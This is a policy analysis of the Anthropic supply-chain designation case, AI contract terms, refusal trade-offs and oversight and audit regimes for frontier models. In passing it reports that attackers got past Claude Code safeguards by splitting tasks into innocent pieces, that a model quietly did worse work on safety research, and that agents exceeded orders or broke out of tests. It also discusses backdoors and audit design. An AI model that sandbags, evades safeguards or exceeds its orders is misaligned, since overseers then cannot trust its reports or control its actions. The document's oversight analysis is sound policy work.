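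The majority reached its result by linking the contract to training. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that reading, a trained refusal fits the statute because it changes how the product operates.

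Almost everything a software company does also fits this definition. Every developer that supplies a frontier model arranges its operation in this sense by training it. National Law Review points out that the definition could also cover an online service that can cut off customers who do not pay, or any company that can send out an update. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether it would cover a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words show that it had other threats in mind.

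The evidence that Claude had failed government users was also weak. The majority pointed to occasions when restrictions trained into the model stopped it from doing what officials asked. But the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic and its partners dealt with them. The majority also cited the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to Lin, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a conversation with another contractor, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he had no objection.

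### The supplier's power over the next version

The majority's argument is strongest on updates. Anthropic cannot access a copy of Claude that the government has installed, and the government dropped its claim that the company could. Anthropic also cannot patch a model as it would patch ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it for use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation anyway, because Anthropic had trained the model and could, at least in principle, supply new versions, which gave it enough influence over the model.

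A department that distrusts a new version can keep the old one, but only for a limited time. At the May hearing, Katsas said it made little difference whether the court considered the current model or the one the department would need three months later, because the two would be "totally different". An armed force that kept an old model could soon fall behind an adversary with a newer one. The supplier therefore has power over the buyer even if it cannot switch the model off remotely.

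Testing reduces this power but does not remove it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". Testers cannot try every situation, so they could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, just as they could miss a planted trigger phrase.

However, every closed model carries this risk, as the government conceded in California. The risk is a reason to test all of them and to have a second supplier ready. It justifies singling out Anthropic only if the company is more likely than others to use its position against the department. Anthropic's refusal of the lawful-use term is weak evidence of that, because the company stated its limits openly before signing and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if the two could not agree. A buyer needs protection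 from changes it cannot foresee, but it can respond to a limit announced in advance by choosing another product.

Better contract terms could deal with much of the remaining risk. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the department needs AI systems it can modify and upgrade, and that its strategy for acquiring the necessary rights is conflicted. Few developers would let a customer retrain their best model, but a contract could let the department keep using an installed version for a fixed period after a dispute, and could require the supplier to disclose any change in what a new version refuses. The department would then have time to move its work without relying on the supplier's goodwill.

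### The rehearing request and the move to other models

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, that Hegseth bypassed the statute's requirement to notify the company and hear its response, and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

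Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely because the same court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer is more cautious, but also thinks the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve Anthropic's chances. As of late November 2026, the court had not announced a decision.

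Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. The ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the federal government. Its effect on contractors is hard to predict, because the standard clause forbids using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The clause clearly covers a company that uses Claude to write missile software. National Law Review finds it less clear whether the clause covers a company whose accounting program contains Claude, and predicts that some firms will drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

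The department had ordered its units on 5 March to remove Claude within 180 days, a period that ended on 1 September. Later that month, most but not all of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. The slow withdrawal and continued use in combat weaken the claim that Claude was too dangerous to keep.

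Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" or for the work Anthropic refused to support. His wording does not rule out the NSA's continued use of Mythos. He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions that go well beyond the two limits both courts describe. But RedState, in a report sympathetic to the government, writes that Anthropic had allowed weapons development.

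### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own classified deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It accepted the lawful-use term but says it keeps similar limits by other means. In its public statement, the company rules out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. It relies on its control of the safeguards and on security-cleared staff who stay involved in the work to enforce these limits. It also keeps the models in the cloud to prevent anyone from building them into a weapon that must operate without a connection.

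OpenAI's limit on weapons is narrower than Anthropic's. The wording OpenAI published forbids its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy does not ban such weapons outright, so the contract allows some uses that Anthropic's limit would have prohibited. OpenAI says the agreement refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, which should prevent the Pentagon from expanding its rights by changing its own policy.

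OpenAI strengthened the surveillance terms in early March after criticism. The amended contract forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources. This addresses part of Amodei's complaint about gaps in the law. However, the word "intentional" leaves open what happens to data the department collects on Americans by accident. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use its services without a further change to the contract. That exclusion may not last, since the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models.

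Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, and outsiders cannot judge whether he was right while the contract's oversight section remains secret. On paper, OpenAI's arrangement gives the supplier more technical control than Anthropic's did. OpenAI can change its safeguards while the department is using the models, whereas Anthropic could not access Claude Gov at all. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate", OpenAI would be at least as great a supply-chain risk as Anthropic. The Pentagon was willing to accept a supplier's technical control once the supplier had conceded the legal right to decide.

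The contract papers released in September raised doubts about how OpenAI would use that control. According to The Intercept, the wording on "Mission Models" called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this wording never reached the final contract, but the redactions make that impossible to check, and neither wants the public to think that the department bought a model that would do anything it was asked. Even if they are right, the papers show that people involved in the negotiations considered requiring fewer refusals in the contract. Such a requirement would have left the supplier much less freedom to strengthen its safeguards.

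### A standard clause for the rest of the government

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies can order from, arranged in August 2025 to supply Claude to all three branches of government, then suspended access as soon as Trump gave his order. In March 2026 it tried to extend the lawful-use approach by proposing a standard AI clause. The draft would have let agencies use a supplier's system for any lawful government purpose and would have overridden conflicting commercial terms. It would also have barred systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

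The ban on refusals is much harder for a supplier to meet than a lawful-use term. A supplier can comply with a lawful-use term by deleting a paragraph from its policy, but it may have to retrain a model to stop the model from refusing. It would also struggle to show which refusals result from a policy. Some refusals are errors, as when a model mistakes a public-health agency's request for a dangerous one. Others protect against disasters that no statute specifically requires an AI company to prevent. A strict reading of the March wording could have counted these refusals as discretionary too.

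GSA revised the draft in June, so the March text shows what the agency first wanted, not what suppliers must accept. The Pentagon does not need GSA's clause to obtain the same right of use, because Hegseth's January order already covers its AI contracts. But a supplier that retrains its main government model to satisfy civilian buyers might well sell the same version to defence customers.

### What fewer refusals gain and cost

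Refusals are a greater obstacle in agent work than in conversation, because one refusal can stop a long task. If a model refuses each step with probability r, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without refusing with probability

(1 − r)^n

Suppose a cyber-defence team gives an agent 20-step tasks, and the model wrongly refuses 3 per cent of legitimate steps. The agent will complete only about 54 per cent of the tasks without interruption. Now suppose an intruder has taken over an employee's account and asks the same agent to carry out a 20-step attack. The intruder's requests look more suspicious, so the model refuses 20 per cent of them. The chance that the agent carries out the whole attack is about 1 per cent.

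| | Strict model | Model with one-tenth as many refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that staff complete a 20-step task | 54% | 94% |
| Chance that an intruder completes a 20-step attack | 1% | 67% |

The looser model is far more dependable for the staff meant to use it, but it also makes a nearly hopeless attack likely to succeed. The figures are invented, and real refusals are not independent. A model that objects to one step may object to the whole task, and an attacker can rephrase a request until the model accepts it. The hackers who misused Claude Code in 2025 got around its safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces. So the strict model probably protects less than the table suggests.

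A model's refusals protect an agency most against a dishonest employee, a stolen account or a hidden instruction in a document, and least against someone who has stolen the weights and can train the refusals away. In the first three cases, the model still runs as its developer trained it. An agency that mainly fears theft of the weights therefore loses little protection by buying a model that refuses less, while an agency with thousands of users loses much more.

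A good compromise is to vary what the model refuses by the user's role. Few employees need a model that writes exploits, so the agency can give that version to a small team on closely monitored machines and a stricter one to everyone else. The agency should also insist that the model refuse openly, so that an officer knows to turn to another tool or a person. If the model quietly does worse work instead, as GPT-6 Astra did on some safety research, the officer may think the result is complete.

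Removing refusals also does not make a model more competent. If Anthropic was right that Claude could not reliably choose targets, a version that never refused would still have chosen them unreliably. The department can run its own tests of this. It should treat a supplier's warning about reliability as information about the product, even when it rejects the supplier's claim to decide how the product is used.

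### Setting the limits by law

Congress could set the rules for the two contested uses. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, proposed in March 2026, would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI to kill without human authorisation, to spy on Americans and to launch nuclear weapons. The main rule on autonomous weapons is now a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a defense secretary can rewrite it.

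If Congress made a use of AI unlawful, every contract that permits "any lawful use" would exclude it, whichever company supplied the model. Suppliers that insist on this limit would no longer lose business to less scrupulous rivals. The department's objection to a private veto would no longer apply, because elected legislators would have set the limit. The limit would also cover open-weight models, which have no supplier to enforce one.

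Legislation is slow and hard to enforce. Congress may take years to agree on a definition of mass surveillance, and the technology will have changed by then. Much of the use is secret, so courts would rarely hear of a breach, and the executive's own lawyers would usually decide what the statute means. A supplier that monitors its model might notice misuse that no judge or legislator would see. Contract limits would therefore still be useful for problems specific to one model, such as a task its developer has found it does badly, while a statute dealt with uses the public would want to forbid however well the model worked.

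Congress could also amend § 4713 to specify whether a limit that a supplier discloses before signing can count as manipulation. If Congress excluded such limits, the Pentagon could still decline to buy from a company whose terms it disliked, and exclude one that hid a restriction in its product or threatened to sabotage the product. But it would lose the power to bar a company from other contractors' defence work merely for refusing a contract term.

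## What must suppliers and agencies test, report and open to audit?

A limit on how an agency uses a model has little effect unless someone outside the operation can find out when the agency or its supplier breaks it. As of early December 2026, US law provides for little such outside scrutiny. The Pentagon must write security rules for the AI it buys, agencies must test what they use, and the leading laboratories voluntarily let a government centre test new models. Most duties to report stolen weights or dangerous behaviour exist only in bills.

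| Measure | Status | What it requires | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act | In force, with no deadline for the rules | The Pentagon must write a security framework and put it into contract rules | Contracts, once the rules exist |
| NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum | In force since 5 June 2026 | Agencies must test AI systems and adopt new governance rules | The chain of command |
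| Testing agreements with the Commerce Department's AI centre | In force, voluntary | Laboratories give access to models before release | None |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill (S. 5601) | Proposed on 29 September 2026 | Large AI contractors must report security practices and incidents | Probably contracts |
| AI incident programme in the 2027 defence bill | House approved it on 22 July 2026 | The Pentagon must let its staff and contractors report AI incidents | Unclear |
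| Warner's bill (S. 5061) | Proposed on 21 July 2026 | Developers must give the NSA access 21 days before release | Fines of at least $100,000 a day |
| American AI Security Act | Proposed on 10 November 2026 | Developers must submit models to an NSA review of 30 to 60 days | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |

### Security rules for the AI the Pentagon buys

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly defence policy law, orders the Pentagon to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. According to Ferraro's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), the framework covers a model's weights, source code and training data, and must address data poisoning, tampering and accidental exposure of data. The most capable systems will face the strictest requirements. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied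 for the provision, also lists theft, risks from employees and incident reporting.

Suppliers have no new duties until the Pentagon writes the framework into its contract rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, and into the programme that certifies contractors' cybersecurity. When it does, it must weigh the benefits of new requirements against how much they would slow AI work. Section 1513 sets no deadline for any of this and required only a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a framework or a draft rule since.

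The AI rules could take years. Congress began the certification programme with the 2020 defence act, and the Pentagon finalised it in autumn 2025. At the same pace, the AI rules would be ready in late 2031. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the House has proposed a special team to clear the backlog of changes to the contract rules.

Even finished rules might not cover the largest AI awards. The four 2025 awards are prototype agreements, so a new clause in the contract rules would not automatically apply to them. For example, ordinary defence contractors must already report an intrusion within 72 hours if it affects certain defence information on their systems. A prototype agreement includes that duty only if the negotiators add it, and a commercial model's weights would not normally count as such information. Section 1513 applies to companies that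 sign "agreements" as well as contracts, so the Pentagon could insist on the new terms in both.

### What replaced the 2024 framework

In 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national-security systems alongside National Security Memorandum 25. The framework prohibited some uses and set out steps for protecting people's rights, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. Agencies no longer have to follow it, because Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance".

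NSPM-11 still requires agencies to test AI systems but leaves the details to later documents. Officials had until 3 September to issue a governance policy with reporting requirements, and until 3 October to submit standard testing methods for White House review. Neither document appears to be public, and parts of the testing methods may stay classified. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", but none of its public orders uses the term. Any duty to report incidents must therefore come from the governance policy or a classified annex.

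EPIC, a privacy group, objects that NSPM-11 gives agencies little information on how to protect rights. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains two milder assessments. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, approves of making tests a condition of contracts, but wants independent evaluation and asks Congress to put the main provisions into law. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, and doubts that people will trust this administration to carry the policy out.

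### Testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed agreements in 2024, renegotiated theirs, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. No statute establishes the center, and any developer can decline to take part.

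Developers often give the centre versions of a model with reduced safeguards, so that testers can see everything it can do. These tests are a good way to learn how much the model could help an attacker, but an agency learns less from them about the version it will install, which may have different safeguards, instructions and tools.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. Its previous director, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his links to Anthropic. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House wants agencies to adopt AI quickly, so it has a reason to dislike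 test results that would delay a purchase.

The June 2026 executive order that created Gold Eagle added a second voluntary channel. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) explains that developers may give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release, that classified benchmarks determine which models qualify, and that the order rules out compulsory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

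Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require developers to give the NSA's AI Security Center a model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release. It covers models that perform well, or could if modified, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A company that broke the rule would have seven days to withdraw the model and provide access. After that, the minimum fine would total $36.5 million over a full year, which a leading developer could afford.

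Warner's bill would compel access to the model but would not let the NSA block its release. The agency would share security guidance that developers could ignore. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would generally make release depend on the NSA's recommendations. It would also cover substantial modifications, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could proceed with the release.

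Holding the weights would let the NSA repeat tests without the developer watching or adjusting the model. But it would put copies of every leading American model in an agency that has lost valuable hacking tools before, and whose hackers would benefit from early access to them. Testing on the developer's computers, with government staff controlling the test questions, would provide much of the same evidence without creating another copy that could be stolen. The NSA could ask for the weights only when a test requires them.

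### What the Banks–Gillibrand bill would make suppliers report

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would impose reporting duties on some of the Pentagon's AI suppliers. It is with the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover companies with defence AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total that have either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did.

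Congress should specify how to count spending toward the $100 million threshold. OpenAI's 2025 agreement alone would bring the company over the threshold if the rule counted ceilings, but would barely contribute if it counted money committed, which was about $2 million by March 2026.

The defence secretary would have to issue detailed regulations within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that suppliers would have to disclose their security measures, who can access the model weights, suspected thefts or sabotage, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours from discovery to report national-security incidents such as stolen weights, and seven days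 to report material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour. The secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees about any incident that posed an acute risk.

Banks worries mainly about spies and disloyal employees. In an October letter to the Pentagon, covered in IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he argued that an insider at an AI company could steal model weights or plant a backdoor in a system that American forces use. He cited a former Google engineer convicted in January of economic espionage. Gillibrand emphasizes the lack of safeguards more as the Pentagon deploys powerful models.

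The notification system grew out of Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which is better drafted in some respects. The newer bill would give a supplier seven days to report a problem after discovering that it is material, so a company that was slow to recognise this would have longer to report. OpenAI was slow in this way when its leaders failed to understand early signs of the July 2026 agent incidents. Under Gillibrand's June bill, the reporting period would start when the supplier discovered behaviour that Pentagon guidance lists or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. Her bill would also put the reporting clause into every agreement to supply a frontier model, including existing agreements, so it would cover prototype agreements.

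The House's version of the 2027 defence bill takes a broader approach to incidents. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* explains that Pentagon and contractor staff could report exploitable weaknesses, as well as cases in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside approved limits or performs much worse than before. The House passed the bill by 219 to 206, but MeriTalk reports that the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version on 14 July. The two chambers must agree on one text before the programme can become law.

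### Three cases

How much the Banks–Gillibrand bill would reveal depends largely on whether the supplier can see what happened.

| Case | On the supplier's own systems | On a classified government network |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | Yes, within 72 hours of discovery | Only if a covered contractor holds the copy and notices the theft |
| An agent exceeds its orders | Yes, within seven days of the supplier finding it material | Only if the supplier can see the agent's activity or the agency reports it to the supplier |
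| An official misuses the model | Does not arise | Probably not |

The bill would help most when model weights are stolen. If the government learned of a theft within days, it could warn the operators of important systems before the thief had used the model much. But a reporting deadline has no effect until somebody notices the theft, and Peter Williams stole hacking tools from Trenchant for three years. The regular certifications might help earlier, because a company that has to list everyone with access to the weights may find that too many people have it.

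If the weights are stolen from a classified cloud, the supplier may not know. Amazon or Microsoft would probably have to report the theft if it ran the cloud, provided its contracts exceeded the threshold. A smaller contractor might not have to, and the bill's reporting duties would not apply to an agency that held the weights itself.

An agent that breaks out of a supplier's test would also lead to a report, but one that reads forbidden files on a classified network probably would not. Anthropic could not have noticed such a breach in Claude Gov, though OpenAI might notice one in its own classified deployment.

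The bill does least about misuse by officials. Suppose an intelligence officer uses a model to compile illegal files on American protesters. The weights are secure and the model has followed instructions, so the supplier has no security incident or strange behaviour to report. The House's programme might not cover the case either, because its definition concerns harm the AI system causes unintentionally. A colleague who knew about the files would be more likely than either reporting system to expose them.

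### What binds the agency

Most existing duties on agencies come from the president. A week after NSPM-11, he issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* on the cybersecurity of national-security systems. According to ExecutiveGov, it directs an interagency committee to set minimum requirements and oversee how agencies carry them out. Officials who ignore these memoranda risk their jobs. But the president can change the rules at any time, and NSPM-11 states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

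Gillibrand's June bill would put stronger duties into law. Before the Pentagon could deploy AI for "high-consequence" work, an official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the system under realistic conditions, set up logs that others could audit, and arranged continuous monitoring. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each kind of system, but in extraordinary circumstances the notice could come up to 48 hours afterwards. The Pentagon would also have to tell Congress within seven days about security incidents it discovered itself, which would close part of the gap in the Banks–Gillibrand bill.

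Her list of high-consequence work includes support for lethal targeting and cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own systems. It does not automatically include a defensive agent on a Pentagon network, even one with administrator access. The secretary could and should add such agents, because their access would let them do serious damage inside the network.

Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would do more to expose misuse. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that it would create confidential and anonymous channels for staff to report misuse of AI, and protect staff who use those channels. The AI INSIGHT Act would help agencies see which AI agents run on their networks, limit the agents' access and shut them down. But it covers only federal civilian systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *House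 Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

### What an audit of a classified deployment would need

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs based only on trust in institutions. An auditor of a classified system needs evidence that would be hard for either the supplier or the unit using the system to alter.

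The agency should start by keeping a record of every version of the model. It should store a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short string calculated from the file, which changes if anyone alters the file. It should also record the model's standing instructions, filters, tools and access rights, because the same weights can behave differently when any of these change. The record should show who approved each change and when. NSPM-11 says no company should be able to materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which is already a reason to keep such a record. U.S. Representative Bynum of Oregon offered an amendment to make contractors submit an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials" before the Pentagon could buy from them.

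The auditor needs logs of what users asked, what the agent read and which commands it ran, stored on machines that neither the agent nor its users can reach. Each log entry can include a fingerprint of the one before, so that anyone who alters an old entry must recalculate all the later ones to hide the change. If a separate office stores the latest fingerprint every day, it can detect even a complete recalculation.

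Nobody can read every log, and random checks easily miss rare misuse. Suppose officials misuse the system in one of every 1,000 sessions. An auditor who reads 300 sessions chosen at random has only a 26 per cent chance of seeing a case:

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26

The auditor would have to read about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Auditors should therefore also search for warning signs, such as requests about named Americans, and use random checks to find what those searches miss.

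They also have to test the version in use, with its real instructions and permissions, on a copy of the network. A tester could place a forbidden file within the agent's reach, hide an instruction in a document or set a task that cannot be completed. If the agent behaves properly in 300 independent trials, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 1 per cent, because an agent that failed 1 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300. But a failure rate just below 1 per cent would still mean almost 100 failures in 10,000 tasks. The agency should keep its limits on the agent's access even after a good test, and repeat the test after each significant change.

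The testers should not report to the unit that wants the system, since its commander may be impatient to use it. They also need questions that the supplier has never seen, because a supplier could train a model to do well on the Pentagon's test data without making it reliable on other tasks.

Finally, someone with a clearance must be able to examine the results without the approval of the commander who runs the system. Warner's bill would create a board that includes outside experts, sponsor them for Top Secret clearances and require them to disclose financial ties. The board would design evaluations, not audit agencies, but the government could recruit auditors the same way.

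### Who could carry out the audit

Existing oversight bodies each have some of the necessary independence, access and skill.

| Reviewer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Cleared investigators inside the department, with broad access to records | The president can dismiss them, and the defence secretary can stop some sensitive inquiries |
| Government Accountability Office | Works for Congress and can compare many agencies | Has limited power to obtain intelligence records |
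| Congressional committees | Can demand answers and withhold money | Have few technical staff and depend on what agencies tell them |
| Outside evaluators | Know how to test frontier models | Often lack clearances and need the supplier's or agency's permission |

An inspector general is best placed to investigate an official's misuse, because investigators can interview staff and compare their accounts with the logs. If the defence secretary blocks an inquiry to protect sensitive operations, Congress must receive notice. But President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025, so the office's independence depends partly on whether the president chooses to leave inspectors general in place.

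The Government Accountability Office would be better at finding out whether agencies generally test what they buy. But it cannot sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, and some prototype agreements exempt suppliers from its audits. Congress could address these exemptions by requiring audit rights in every AI agreement above a certain size.

Outside evaluators could support government reviews by supplying the technical skill that both bodies may lack. Gottheimer doubts that such organisations have the capacity or clearances to replace those reviews, and he is probably right for now. But an inspector general could hire a few cleared specialists to run the tests while government investigators controlled the inquiry and reported the results to the committees.

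*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force that negotiated them, also leads much of the Pentagon's AI buying. The auditors may find weak security at a supplier, but they have no evident right to inspect how an agency uses the model.

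### Cost, speed, secrecy and a new store of sensitive data

Companies may object that certification every 90 days costs too much. If a supplier needs five people at $300,000 a year each, the work costs $1.5 million a year. That is 1.5 per cent of the income from a contract that pays $100 million a year, but most of the income from an agreement under which the Pentagon has spent only $2 million. Letting suppliers certify "no change" for most items would reduce the cost, and incident reports cost little unless something goes wrong.

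Delay is a stronger objection to compulsory tests before release. American models lead Chinese ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and a 60-day review would use up much of that lead and hold back defenders who want to find flaws first. A short, fixed deadline like the one in the Gottheimer–Lawler bill limits the delay, and the government could let selected defenders use the model during the review. The objection applies much less to the other duties, because incident reports don't delay deployment and an agency can test a new version while staff keep using the old one.

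Secret operations can be audited, since investigators with clearances already examine secret programmes. Agencies will also object that audits endanger these operations, and that risk is a reason to use few auditors and protect their findings. Agencies could publish the number of incidents, tests and overdue repairs without naming the operations involved. Suppliers have trade secrets to protect too, and Gillibrand's June bill would require the Pentagon to set up procedures for doing so.

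The hardest objection to answer is that the reports would be valuable to a spy. They would describe weaknesses in frontier models, list the people who can access the weights and reveal which thefts the government has noticed. Each additional recipient would also make the reports easier to steal. Under Gillibrand's June bill, each incident report would go to at least six Pentagon offices, and the armed services committees would receive a summary.

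The Pentagon could reduce this risk by splitting the reports. The first notice need only name the affected model, briefly describe the incident and give a contact. One well-protected office could hold the technical details and release them to people who need them for a repair or an investigation. The full list of staff with access could stay on suppliers' own systems, where inspectors could examine it. The Pentagon would still have to protect a small collection of dangerous information, but without the reports it might unknowingly keep using a stolen or compromised model.

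## Who gets access, and what happens to those left out?

Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld their strongest cyber capabilities from the general public and given selected defenders access first. The companies chose those defenders themselves until June 2026, when the US government began to influence the selection. The government's own civilian cyber agency waited about two months for access to Mythos. A US order later cut off foreign users of a newer version without warning.

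### The case for letting defenders in first

If a developer releases a model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders start searching for flaws at the same time. The defenders' job takes longer because they must also write, test and install a fix. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to find a flaw and build an exploit, while the software's maker and its customers need 90 days to find and repair it. After a simultaneous release, the attacker can use the exploit for 60 days. If the defenders start 60 days early, they finish on the day the exploit is ready.

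Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that defenders need the model itself because older methods missed many of the flaws it found. One of these flaws was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem.

The argument depends on how long the head start lasts. In early June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without adequate safeguards. By late August, Defense One was already describing similar models from OpenAI and other developers. By November, open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws reported to them, so many had not finished before similar models appeared.

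An organisation without access still benefits when its software suppliers have it. A hospital can install Microsoft's patches without using Mythos. It therefore makes sense to admit the makers of widely used software first, as Anthropic did. The company estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But no outside vendor will search the programs that a government wrote for itself, or notice that one of its servers has the wrong settings, so somebody working for the government has to do that.

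### How the companies decide who gets in

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name most of them. The company offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners could use the model to search their own code and open-source software, and to run penetration tests.

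In June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos. They came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet security requirements first. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 and noted that Anthropic would not name the new organisations. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A private company was deciding which power utilities could use the best available defensive tool, and those it rejected had no public criteria to cite in an appeal.

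The rules became clearer in October, when Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing's members into the top tier. The program's help page lists three tiers.

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
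| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants for the lowest tier must prove their identity, describe their work and state that they use basic account protections. The higher tiers also require background checks, limits on outgoing network traffic and devices that the organisation controls. A red team must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Every tier forbids extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data.

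Anthropic normally keeps enrolled users' data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time. However, organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work, which will make it harder for Anthropic to investigate any misuse by them afterwards.

A government red team can apply, but it must give Anthropic its name, its leader's name and its approximate size. A civilian agency could do this easily, but an intelligence service would probably want a separate arrangement. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier, so a foreign bank or power company that wants this tier effectively needs approval from both.

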